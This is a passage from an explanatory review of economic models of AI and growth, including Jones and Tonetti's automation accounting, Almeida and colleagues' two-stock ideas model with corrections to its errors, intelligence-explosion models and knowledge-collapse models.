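They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate, but only on the tasks they already did in 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The reason is Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often end up with a smaller share of the economy. When machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become so cheap that hardly any spending goes to them, and further improvement barely raises overall productivity.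 In this hypothetical economy, the capital share falls to almost zero, while in reality it reached 42%.

This effect appears in data on computers. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computing fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%.

The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast even if firms could never have used them for new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti think unlikely. It also depends almost entirely on the chatbot's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was half that estimate, the baseline rises to 1.1% a year, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains almost none of the growth.

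The figures also changed between versions. In the January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people across the sectors, and freezing automation eliminated essentially all productivity growth. The draft called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in the results so far. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk, put automation's contribution at around half. The 87% figure comes from the March version, which has a gap of at least 3 points across sectors and still warns that the numbers may change.

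### Simulations of future growth

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add an ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, new ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than they would have been at a constant 2%. Growth speeds up for at least 50 years rather than stagnating, but so slowly that someone living through it might not notice.

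What happens after that depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities:

- Machines eventually take over every task. Growth then explodes.
- People always do 3% of the tasks. Growth first accelerates and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at what they do.
- The share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth keeps rising towards a high but finite rate.

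The three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades couldn't show which one the economy is on. Only the path with permanent human tasks ends in stagnation, meaning that growth slows despite AI. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% figure "via introspection", rather than measuring it, to be consistent with the low baseline in their data. If AI tools helped people improve at the last human tasks by 2% a year, growth in the same model would settle at about 2%.

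The third possibility is their main scenario, and a single number F sums up how strongly growth feeds on itself in it. If F is below 1, long-run growth is

F × n/(1 − F),

and if F is above 1, growth explodes. The historical pattern gives F = 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. The approach takes so long because F is close to 1. This makes the distant future extremely sensitive to small errors. With F = 0.9 the final rate would be 9%, and slightly above 1 there would be no final rate at all.

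The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The explosion takes about 40 years, rather than the few years that an F of about 2 might suggest, because the weak links have to be automated first. The starting growth rate is already twice the historical US average, so the simulation does not describe a continuation of the present economy.

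In slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), dated 1 May, Charles Jones projects that incomes in 2060 would be 15% above the old trend if AI continues past patterns, down from 19% in the January draft. In the faster scenario, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two scenarios.

### Is σ really that low?

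A value of 0.3 for σ is in line with research on how easily capital replaces labour. The average in one review of many studies is 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ, because firms in the data could also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The share of income spent on computing has fallen, which also supports a value below 1. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share on it.

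This evidence does not determine σ exactly. The accounting uses only the ratio of the automation rate to 1 − σ, so an error in one number can offset an error in the other. At σ = 0.5 and the chatbot's automation rate, the baseline falls to −0.9% a year, and freezing automation would have eliminated 134% of productivity growth. This would mean that people became steadily worse at their jobs or that something else lowered productivity every year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or the chatbot overstated how fast tasks were automated.

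An overstatement would also change the forecast. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links F to the data:

F ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

The 0.5% is human improvement, and the 3% is the current growth of total output. Halving the automation rate from 1.7% to 0.85% lowers F to about 0.57 and long-run growth in the main scenario to about 1.3% a year. With an automation rate of about 1.05%, growth would eventually return to 2%. So if the chatbot's estimate of the automation rate is more than about 60% too high, and other sources of productivity growth fade out as they do in the simulation, growth in this model slows in the long run instead of speeding up.

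### Will machines take over tasks faster than before?

Critics mostly argue that the historical automation rate is too low for AI. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Charles Jones's faster scenario. The blogger argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks, so growth depends entirely on the arrival of general-purpose AI and robots. Earlier machines each did one kind of job, while AI systems can apply what they learn from one task to another. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

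Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades: rewiring a renovated building, teaching in a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor instead predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and that the remaining limits will be things like energy. Most of these jobs are physical or depend on human contact, so rapid progress in coding or mathematics doesn't show which prediction is right.

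Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by a US defence agency in 2005 but have taken more than 20 years to become a business. He also recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Both examples come from a time when AI was far less capable. They suggest that forecasters overlook tasks, but they are weaker evidence that automating the remaining tasks will take just as long.

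Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more technical objection that the model contains hardly anything specific to AI and that economists could have written it ten years ago. One proposed addition is digital workers, whose number investment can increase. The model already counts any machine that does a human task as capital, so adding digital workers changes less than it seems to. They would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if they became cheaper faster than other machines did, and either would amount to a higher automation rate.

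Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI there can't improve itself separately from the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues built a model with separate fields, in which automation overcomes the bottlenecks if it is fast enough. Whether it will be that fast is again the open question.

### Working around a weak link

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Coey argues that in practice, firms would direct research towards the weak links, the tasks that hold everything else back, because improving them would be profitable.

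*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a process of this kind, in which machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks complement one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with little data. These weak links catch up, and automation keeps spreading fast enough to outweigh Baumol's cost disease, so the capital share rises. The model can't show how much data a machine would need to calm a frightened patient, or whether anyone could collect it.

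People also use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done either by machines or by people, and that better computers don't make people better at purely human tasks. But if an electrician with an AI assistant finds faults twice as fast, a weak link gets stronger even though a person still does the work. Coey suggests modelling such tasks as joint work by people and machines. The change would matter unless AI help stayed confined to the easy parts of a job.

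Finally, a firm can redesign its product so that making it no longer requires the difficult task. A builder who can't automate wiring on site could order rooms with the cables already installed. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat new methods as better ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers replaced the ox and plough with a tractor that steers by satellite. This approach covers many redesigns, but not those that remove a task from the list.

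Redesign can also create new weak links. Bronwyn Hall, who commented on Benjamin Jones's paper, notes that computers radically improved key tasks in particle physics, while people's share of the important research tasks stayed high. New instruments can create new work for researchers, and if AI does the same in other fields, people could keep a large part of the work long after machines have learned to do all of today's tasks.

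## AI as a second stock of knowledge that still depends on people

Most of the models discussed so far have a single stock of ideas, so a better AI algorithm and a better fertiliser count as the same kind of progress. Almeida and colleagues give AI knowledge its own stock and equation. In their main model, AI knowledge makes researchers in other fields more productive, and ideas from those fields make AI researchers more productive. The long-run growth of both stocks still depends on how fast the number of human researchers grows.

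The paper came out as a discussion paper in January 2024, and RePEc, a database of economics research, still listed no journal version in December 2026. The paper has several errors, some of which change the results.

### How the two stocks feed each other

Call general ideas A₁ and AI knowledge A₂. R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of researchers in the two fields. Apart from the notation, the main model is

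growth rate of A₁ = (A₂ × R₁)^λ₁ × A₁^(−β₁)

growth rate of A₂ = (A₁ × R₂)^λ₂ × A₂^(−β₂).

Each line is the familiar ideas production function, except that the other field's knowledge multiplies the number of researchers. If AI knowledge doubles, 1,000 chemists do the work of 2,000.

On a balanced growth path, both growth rates (g₁ and g₂) are constant, so the terms on the right must cancel as before. Researchers grow at the rate of population growth, n. That gives

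g₁ = (λ₁/β₁) × (g₂ + n)

g₂ = (λ₂/β₂) × (g₁ + n).

Almeida and colleagues set β₁ = 3.1 for general ideas and β₂ = 0.4 for AI, with both λs at 0.8. With population growth of 1% a year, general ideas grow at 1.6% a year and AI knowledge at 5.2%. If AI knowledge stood still, general ideas would grow at 0.26%. Growth in AI knowledge therefore makes long-run growth about six times as fast, and incomes double in about 44 years instead of 270.

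The feedback loop is too weak to make growth explode. If AI knowledge rises by 1%, general ideas eventually rise by 0.26% (0.8/3.1), which adds only another 0.52% to AI knowledge, because λ₂/β₂ is 2. When both βs are above zero, growth settles down if β₁ × β₂ (here 1.24) is larger than λ₁ × λ₂ (here 0.64).

This is a large growth effect, but both growth rates are proportional to population growth, n. If n halves to 0.5%, general ideas grow at 0.8%, and if the population is constant, long-run growth is zero. Growth would slow from the 2% a year typical of the United States, despite AI.

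### How hard is AI research?

The result depends heavily on β₂, the rate at which AI research gets harder. With everything else unchanged, the long-run growth rates are:

| β₂ | General ideas | AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.2% | 23% |
| below about 0.21 | growth explodes | growth explodes |

Almeida and colleagues took the value 0.4 from Bloom and colleagues' work on the semiconductor industry, so it describes chips, not AI algorithms. When progress is measured by the number of transistors on a chip, Bloom and colleagues' estimate is 0.2, which is just low enough for an explosion. Whether this model has a steady state therefore depends on which of the two measures of progress in the semiconductor industry is used.

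There is some reason to think β₂ is above zero for AI software too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI developers have already used up some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers can make each of these improvements only once. But such examples aren't enough to determine whether β₂ is 0.2 or 0.4.

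The calibration also combines inconsistent values. Bloom and colleagues calculated their βs assuming λ = 1, but Almeida and colleagues use them with λ = 0.8. If λ is 0.8, the same data imply βs about a fifth lower, roughly 2.5 and 0.32. General ideas then grow at 5.8% a year instead of 1.6%, and AI knowledge grows at 17%. The model still has a steady state, but growth is nearly three times as fast as US growth has been.

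A second problem has the opposite effect. In the two-stock model, AI knowledge multiplies the number of researchers, but Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort leaves it out. If past software and computers count as an early form of AI knowledge, effective effort rose much faster than their figures show, and β₁ would have to be higher to explain why growth didn't speed up. With the original λs, doubling β₁ to 6.2 lowers the growth of general ideas to about 0.5%. Nobody has estimated the two-stock model directly, which Almeida and colleagues list as future work, so the 1.6% is best read as an illustration.

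### The burst before the slowdown

Almeida and colleagues also simulate the model for the United States up to 2100 in two ways, using population projections from the Census Bureau.

First, they put each year's projected population growth into the long-run formulas. The growth of general ideas falls from 0.8% a year to about −0.1% by the end of the century, and that of AI knowledge falls from nearly 3% to −0.5%. They write that population growth falls from 0.5% to −1.0%, but their results fit a fall to only −0.1%. With population growth at −1.0%, the formulas would give −1.6% for general ideas and −5.2% for AI knowledge.

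Second, they follow the economy year by year from an assumed starting point. AI knowledge grows extremely fast at first, and the growth of general ideas speeds up too, but by less. The burst lasts around ten years, and then both growth rates fall. In 2100, general ideas still grow at 2.6% a year and AI knowledge at 9.0%. With different parameters (β₁ = 0.2, β₂ = 0.14 and both λs at 0.1), the burst is smaller and lasts longer.

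Almeida and colleagues conclude that the growth of ideas closely follows population in the long run. Their formulas support this, but population doesn't drive the year-by-year simulation. With a constant number of researchers, the equations imply that a large burst of growth eventually fades, so that t years after it begins, general ideas grow at about 2/t and AI knowledge at about 6.5/t. After 77 years, these rates are 2.6% and 8.4%, which are close to the paper's figures for 2100 even though this calculation assumes no change in population. Most of the growth that remains in 2100 is therefore left over from the burst.

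The model takes a very long time to reach its long-run growth rates. If n is again 1% and both stocks start out growing at twice their long-run rates, at 3.2% and 10.4% a year, general ideas still grow at 2.4% a year after 50 years and 2.1% after a century. The long-run rate of 1.6% is therefore a poor predictor of the growth that anyone alive today would experience.

The model can produce a burst, but the burst's size depends on an arbitrary choice of units, so it isn't a forecast either. Almeida and colleagues start with 32.1 units of general knowledge for every 0.81 units of AI knowledge, figures they take from a study of innovation in European firms. But their equations contain no constants that would match these units to actual growth in the first year. Measuring both stocks in units half as large would double both numbers without changing the economy, yet the model's first-year growth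 of general ideas would fall by about 80%, while that of AI knowledge would rise by about 32%.

### What happens when the number of researchers falls

A more basic problem is that the model's own equations rule out negative growth rates. Almeida and colleagues report that when population falls by 1% a year, general ideas shrink by 1.6% a year and AI knowledge by 5.2%. But the right-hand side of each equation is a product of positive numbers, so people always discover something, however few researchers are left. The long-run formulas assume that growth settles at a constant rate, which it never does when the population is shrinking.

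Growth fades towards zero instead. Suppose the economy is on its balanced growth path, with general ideas growing at 1.6% a year, when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year. The growth rate of general ideas halves to about 0.8% after 50 years and is below 0.5% after a century. The stock of general ideas eventually levels off at four times its starting level, and AI knowledge at about 90 times.

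Living standards reach a ceiling, as in Jones's analysis of a declining population, but AI raises that ceiling considerably. In a one-stock model with the same λ, β₁ and initial growth rate of 1.6%, general ideas would level off at 1.9 times their starting level.

A stock of knowledge can shrink if people forget things or old knowledge stops being useful. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes a model in which the stock can shrink. When it is very large, new ideas become so hard to produce that innovation drops sharply. The stock then shrinks, which makes innovation easier again, and the economy can overshoot in the other direction.

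With such losses, the two-stock model could produce the reported negative rates, but only if people lost more than 1.6% of general ideas and more than 5.2% of AI knowledge every year. Almeida and colleagues assume no losses.

### Two other ways AI could help researchers

Their paper contains two more models. In one, AI raises the returns to research effort by helping researchers rule out dead ends early. The exponent λ is no longer a fixed number but grows with AI knowledge:

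λ = ψ × ln(A₂),

where ψ (psi) measures how much AI helps. AI knowledge grows at a rate g₂ that the model takes as given. If the number of researchers is constant, the long-run growth of general ideas works out as

g₁ = ψ × ln(R) × g₂/β.

Almeida and colleagues print a different result because they swapped the two growth rates in the previous step. Their fraction has β in the numerator and ψ in the denominator, which can't be what they meant, because growth would then be faster the harder research gets and slower the more AI helps.

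The corrected formula is also flawed, because the growth rate it gives depends on the units used to count researchers. With 10 million researchers, β = 3.1, ψ = 0.05 and AI knowledge growing at 5% a year, general ideas grow at 1.3% a year. If we count the same people in thousands, R is 10,000 and growth drops to 0.74%. A country's growth can't depend on this choice, so the model needs a fixed reference point for R before it can produce meaningful numbers.

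If the population grows, growth in this model rises without limit. This is an explosion by definition, but a very slow one. With the same numbers and population growth of 1%, growth eventually rises by only about 0.16 percentage points per century. If the population shrinks, growth again fades to zero, although the paper states that it falls towards minus infinity.

In the last model, AI helps researchers find and combine what earlier researchers discovered. The more AI knowledge there is relative to general ideas, the less quickly general research gets harder:

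β₁ = 1 − ln(c + A₂/A₁),

where c is a constant. If AI knowledge became plentiful enough, β₁ would reach zero and growth would no longer need more researchers, as in Romer's model. General ideas do nothing for AI research here, however, so AI knowledge follows the ordinary one-stock formula and grows at λn/β₂ in the long run. General ideas can't stay ahead of it forever, because A₂/A₁ would fall and general research would get harder again. Both stocks must end up growing at the same rate.

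With the paper's values (λ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.14) and population growth of 0.5%, that rate is 0.36% a year. Almeida and colleagues report close to 15%, falling to nearly −3% by the end of the century. Neither figure satisfies the equation for AI knowledge. Their formula for the long-run rate also gives a number close to zero, rather than 15%, when applied to their own starting values. The corrected version still supports their general conclusion that long-run growth depends on population, but it makes the outlook considerably worse than they describe.

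### If AI systems do the research

All three models assume that only people count as researchers, so AI knowledge can make a chemist more productive but can't replace her. Almeida and colleagues defend this assumption by calling AI that could substitute for all human labour "science fiction". They wrote that in early 2024, when they could still cite a *Nature* article for the claim that no AI had made a genuine theoretical discovery. That defence is much weaker now that AI systems make discoveries.

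In an article for the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag and Ozimek describe the opposite vision, held by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, of millions of independent, highly intelligent agents that people can send off to do projects. If such agents count as researchers, research effort can grow much faster than the population. The main model's growth rates are proportional to the growth of research effort, so if effort grows by 10% a year in both fields and nothing else in the model changes, general ideas grow at 16% a year and AI knowledge at 52%.

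Effort growth of 10% a year is modest next to the recent growth in computing power, though nobody knows how long it could last. A more careful test has the economy pay for its artificial researchers. As in Jones's one-stock model, machines do a share of the research, and their number grows in step with output. With the paper's parameters and population growth of 1%, general ideas grow at 3.1% a year if machines do 30% of the research in both fields, and at 8% if they do half. Above about 63%, growth explodes because AI research gets harder so slowly. In the one-stock model with β = 3.1, even full automation of research didn't lead to an explosion.

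The main model also leaves out the feedback people worry about most, in which AI helps to improve AI. Its second equation contains only general ideas and human researchers, so AI knowledge helps every field except AI itself. Yet Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones.

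The model can easily include this by letting AI knowledge multiply the number of AI researchers too. The exponent on A₂ in the second equation then rises from −0.4 to −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4, so AI research gets easier as AI knowledge accumulates. Starting from growth rates of 1.6% and 5.2%, with population still growing by 1% a year, AI knowledge grows by about 17% a year after 20 years. Both growth rates become infinite after a little over 30 years. General ideas respond slowly, growing at only about 2.6% a year after 20 years, so someone looking at incomes would see little sign of the coming acceleration.

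Almeida and colleagues simulated this case without describing it as AI doing AI research. In one of their scenarios, the exponent is +0.4 and the population shrinks by 1% a year. They find that growth can still explode, and describe this as happening from almost any starting point, but it depends on the initial growth rates. AI knowledge that already grows by more than 2% a year speeds up despite the loss of researchers, but if both stocks start out growing slowly enough, growth fades to zero. They treat the scenario as a special case, and it is one of the "specific and perhaps unlikely" combinations behind their conclusion that an explosion isn't imminent. However, this combination follows from their standard parameters once AI contributes as much to its own development as to other research.

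More recent models of AI progress start from this feedback. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the same ideas production function for software, but AI systems enlarge the research workforce, so effort can grow without more people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* holds human labour fixed and states the condition for sustained acceleration in terms of a number, r*. Each additional 1% of cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, changes the growth rate of AI technology by r* − 1 percent. If r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, any acceleration is temporary. At exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate even though the number of human researchers never rises.

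An explosion in these equations needn't mean one in reality. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* extends work by researchers who interpret infinite progress in finite time as the point where their model breaks down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that the usual formula makes research harder in the same proportion at every level of technology, so diminishing returns alone can never stop progress. Real progress may be less regular. The paper sketches a path on which AI first improves at the steady pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the research, and finally settles at a constant but much faster "machine-speed" rate. Growth would rise and then level off, whereas in Almeida and colleagues' burst it falls back to where it began.

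Almeida and colleagues multiply AI knowledge by the number of researchers, so in their model enough AI can make up for almost any shortage of people. They don't make the best argument for tying research to population, which is that some research tasks may always need people, and these bottlenecks would eventually make research effort depend on population again.

### How AI could lower growth in the two-stock model

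In the main model, AI raises long-run growth whenever the population grows. It could slow growth only if it also changed one of the model's fixed parameters.

AI could lower long-run growth if it slows population growth. In an earlier paper by Almeida and Sequeira, automation reduces the number of children people want if it greatly raises the price of labour-intensive work relative to work that machines can do, but can increase that number if the price rises less. In Costanzo's model, further automation leads people to have children later. The fall in population growth would have to be very large to cancel the benefits of AI. General ideas grow at 1.6 times the rate of population growth with AI and at 0.26 times that rate without it, so AI would have to push population growth from 1% to below 0.16% to leave long-run growth lower than it would have been without AI.

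AI could also reduce λ by making researchers duplicate more of each other's work. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, lists several ways this might happen. Researchers may spend more time on routine "mundane knowledge work", a few leading organisations may get so far ahead that AI spreads slowly to the rest, and careless use of AI may produce results that nobody can reproduce. The evidence on routine work comes from a study of bioscientists, who ended up checking and standardising data and supervising laboratory robots.

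If λ fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in both fields, general ideas would grow at about 0.7% a year instead of 1.6%. In an economy whose AI knowledge doesn't grow, the rate is 0.26%. AI would have to lower λ to about 0.37 to bring growth below that.

Most of these problems probably wouldn't change λ. Suppose every researcher loses a fifth of the working day to checking what AI systems produce. Effective research effort drops by 20% once and then grows as fast as before, so this is a level effect. The loss is still large, because each field also loses some of the other's discoveries, and general ideas end up about 30% below where they would have been. λ would fall only if the waste got worse as research expanded, for example because more and more researchers used the same AI tools and pursued the same ideas.

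## AI that changes what researchers learn and where they search

In most of the models so far, better AI either raises research productivity or leaves it unchanged. But AI also changes what people learn and which problems they choose, and several economists have shown how this could make human research less productive. In one of these models, though, the economy can grow faster even as AI makes each researcher less productive.

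### When AI condenses knowledge for people

Scientists spend much of their time on work that prepares them to think, such as searching, calculating and plotting. In 1960, the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider estimated that such work took up about 85% of his own "thinking" time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) build a growth model in which AI takes over this preparation. AI condenses existing knowledge, and people combine what remains into new ideas.

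The amount of condensed knowledge that reaches a researcher is

x = N/T,

where N is the stock of knowledge and T is the level of AI technology. (Mi and colleagues write A for AI technology, but here A stands for the stock of ideas.) For a given stock of knowledge, AI that is twice as advanced halves the amount a researcher has to take in.

There is an ideal amount, x̂ ("x-hat"). With less than this, people have too little to combine, and with more, they can't cope with it all. Research productivity, the growth that each researcher achieves, therefore follows an inverted U:

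research productivity = peak × exp(−b × [ln(x/x̂)]²).

The number b measures how sharply productivity falls as a researcher moves away from the ideal amount. With b = 1, a researcher who gets half or twice the ideal amount is 38% less productive than at the peak.

The stock of knowledge N grows ν (nu) times as fast as A, where ν is above 0 and at most 1. AI technology grows at a fixed rate m. On a balanced growth path x is constant, so N and T must grow at the same rate. That gives

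long-run growth rate of A = m/ν.

Faster AI progress therefore always raises long-run growth in this model. It lowers research productivity only if x is moderately below the ideal, a range Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap". In that range, it isn't worth moving enough people into research for knowledge to keep pace with AI, so AI filters out more of what people could have used and x drops further. If x is very low, faster AI progress raises x, and if x is above the ideal, more condensing helps.

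Suppose ν = 1 and b = 1, with the standard assumptions of a 3% discount rate and logarithmic utility. If x starts at 78% of the ideal amount, speeding up AI progress from 2% to 2.5% a year lowers x to 71% of the ideal. Each researcher becomes about 5% less productive, but growth still rises from 2% to 2.5% because the share of people working in research increases from 50% to 66%.

Those shares are implausibly high, and with the same preferences and 2% growth, any economy in the trap has at least 40% of its people in research. The model places an economy with fewer researchers above the ideal amount, where faster AI makes research more productive. This gives little reason to think that we are in the trap today, though it isn't conclusive, because the model describes what a benevolent planner would choose and real economies may employ too few researchers.

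Mi and colleagues illustrate the trap with grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and road builders later used to make highways safer in the rain. A specialised AI tool at a road-building company might discard research on runways as irrelevant. This risk is real, but researchers in the model can't respond to it. If they could tell the AI to condense less, they would bring x back up to the ideal amount and escape the trap, unless they didn't know what they were missing.

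The growth result depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI improves at the rate m whatever happens in the rest of the economy. In the model, AI costs nothing and nobody works on it. If m were zero, x would keep rising as knowledge accumulated, people would become more and more overloaded, and growth would fade to zero. AI progress plays the same role here as population growth in Jones's models.

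If AI research also needed people, the trap could make them less productive too, and m would fall. In the example, if a 5% loss of productivity slowed AI progress by 5%, growth would be about 2.4% instead of 2.5%. AI progress would have to slow by a fifth for growth to fall back to 2%. So AI could slow growth through the trap, but only if AI research depended on human productivity much more strongly than in this example.

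### Why researchers might search closer to home

Many discoveries combine ideas from distant fields. Astronomers used existing algorithms to sharpen the blurred first images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later adopted the algorithms for early screening. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask whether AI encourages firms to attempt more of these combinations.

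In this model, distant ideas are harder to combine, but the resulting discoveries are larger. AI makes every combination easier and helps most with the distant ones, so firms at first choose ideas that are further apart. But a distant combination also opens up more opportunities for rivals, who have the same AI and can soon replace the resulting product with a better one. Once AI does enough of the research, this threat outweighs the technical advantage, and firms choose ideas that are closer together.

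Growth depends on how often discoveries happen as well as on how large they are. In the main simulation, the distance between ideas peaks when AI does about 80% of research tasks, but growth keeps rising after that because discoveries become more frequent. In a second simulation, distant discoveries give rivals more opportunities, and new firms enter research more easily. Distance then peaks at 25% automation and growth at about 70%. The model's equations give roughly these results for the second case:

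| Share of research tasks done by AI | Gain from each discovery | Frequency of discoveries (no AI = 1) | Growth (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 22% | 3 | 4.1 |
| 70% | 13% | 9 | 8.0 |
| Almost all | 7% | 16 | 7.5 |

In the model, going from 70% automation to almost full automation lowers the growth rate by about 6%, but growth is still more than seven times what it would be without AI. Only the comparisons are meaningful, because the model's growth rates never exceed 0.2% a year.

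The turn towards nearby ideas also requires distant discoveries to create more opportunities for rivals. Bazzichi and colleagues show that, without this condition, automation never reduces how far researchers search. Their model also leaves out the rising difficulty of research, so it works like Romer's case. With β around 3, most of these differences would eventually become level effects.

In other models, the effect of AI capability runs in the opposite direction. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, studies AI that is good at filling gaps between things people already know. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary of his work, moderately capable AI leads scientists to prefer incremental research, and only very capable AI pushes them towards novelty. In a related growth model, he finds that this push can slow growth because it spreads knowledge too thinly. The models therefore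 differ on whether better AI makes research bolder and whether bolder research would be good for growth.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

AI could do more lasting damage if people stopped learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies people, such as doctors, investors and programmers, who learn in order to make good decisions. A doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about the patient. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who knows all of a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

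People acquire both kinds through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and may also post the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. She benefits mostly from the repair, while the post mainly helps others. If AI can repair her system, she has much less reason to investigate the bug, and nobody writes the post. The community then learns less, even though each person's decision is sensible.

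X stands for how accurately people know the general facts. Those facts change over time as new diseases and technologies appear, so old knowledge gradually loses its value:

1/X next period = 1/(X now + new learning) + Σ².

Σ² (sigma squared) measures how fast the world changes. If it is 0.1 and everyone stops learning, X falls from 1 to 0.5 after ten periods and to 0.1 after 90. The "knowledge collapse" that Acemoglu and colleagues describe can therefore be slow.

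Whether X can fall all the way to zero depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards for learning. Suppose shared knowledge has dropped to a hundredth of an already low level:

1. Little knowledge remains to go out of date, so people need only a ten-thousandth of the previous effort to maintain it.
2. Specific knowledge is also less useful now, so the reward for effort falls to about a tenth.
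3. If the elasticity of effort is 2, a tenfold fall in the reward cuts effort to a hundredth. That is far more than enough, and knowledge recovers.
4. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth. That is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI advice reduces shared knowledge, but no finite level of accuracy makes that knowledge collapse. If the elasticity is above 4, shared knowledge falls towards zero in an economy that starts with too little of it, and more accurate advice raises the starting level needed to avoid this. Once the advice passes a certain level of accuracy in this second case, shared knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

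People are best off with AI that is fairly accurate but not too accurate. The best level of accuracy can be close to the level at which collapse becomes inevitable. In a very large community that pools what its members learn, with an elasticity of 5, it is 83% of that level. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a possible policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

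This model has no long-run growth even without AI, because X can never exceed 1/Σ². It therefore can't show that AI permanently lowers the growth rate. It does show how AI could make people worse off than without it, with incomes falling during the transition. In a growth model, the same mechanism would mean that people forget or neglect ideas faster than they replace them.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model on five grounds, among them that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. This is a serious gap. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning makes people learn about a third less. Such a strong response seems unlikely where institutions require a minimum of learning, as in medical training, an example Acemoglu and colleagues give. It seems more plausible among people who answer programming questions in their spare time. Acemoglu and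 colleagues cite a study that found less activity on Stack Overflow as programmers turned to AI, but lower activity doesn't show how much less they learned.

The threshold is also higher if people's contributions to general knowledge shrink proportionally less than their effort. If halving effort reduces these contributions by only about 30%, collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

AI might also offset lower effort by combining people's knowledge more effectively. Acemoglu and colleagues find that its ability to do this must improve very quickly as AI becomes more accurate, or shared knowledge will vanish in the long run. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

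### AI as a guide to promising combinations

AI might give researchers access to more knowledge instead of filtering it out. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) starts from the number of ways people can combine ideas. Ten ideas allow 1,024 combinations, 20 allow more than a million and 30 more than a billion, but nearly all are useless. AI can help people reach relevant knowledge or predict which combinations will work.

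These two kinds of help have different effects on growth. In the model, a researcher can use A^φ of the A ideas that exist, with φ between 0 and 1. If there are a million ideas, she can use 1,000 of them when φ = 0.5 and almost 4,000 when φ = 0.6. Long-run growth is λn/β, where n is population growth and β = 1 − φ. If λ = 1 and population grows by 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently raises growth from 2% to 2.5% a year.

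Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI's advantage in searching combinations of ideas eventually fades away, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Better predictions therefore raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If even a small part of the advantage lasted, growth would eventually rise without limit.

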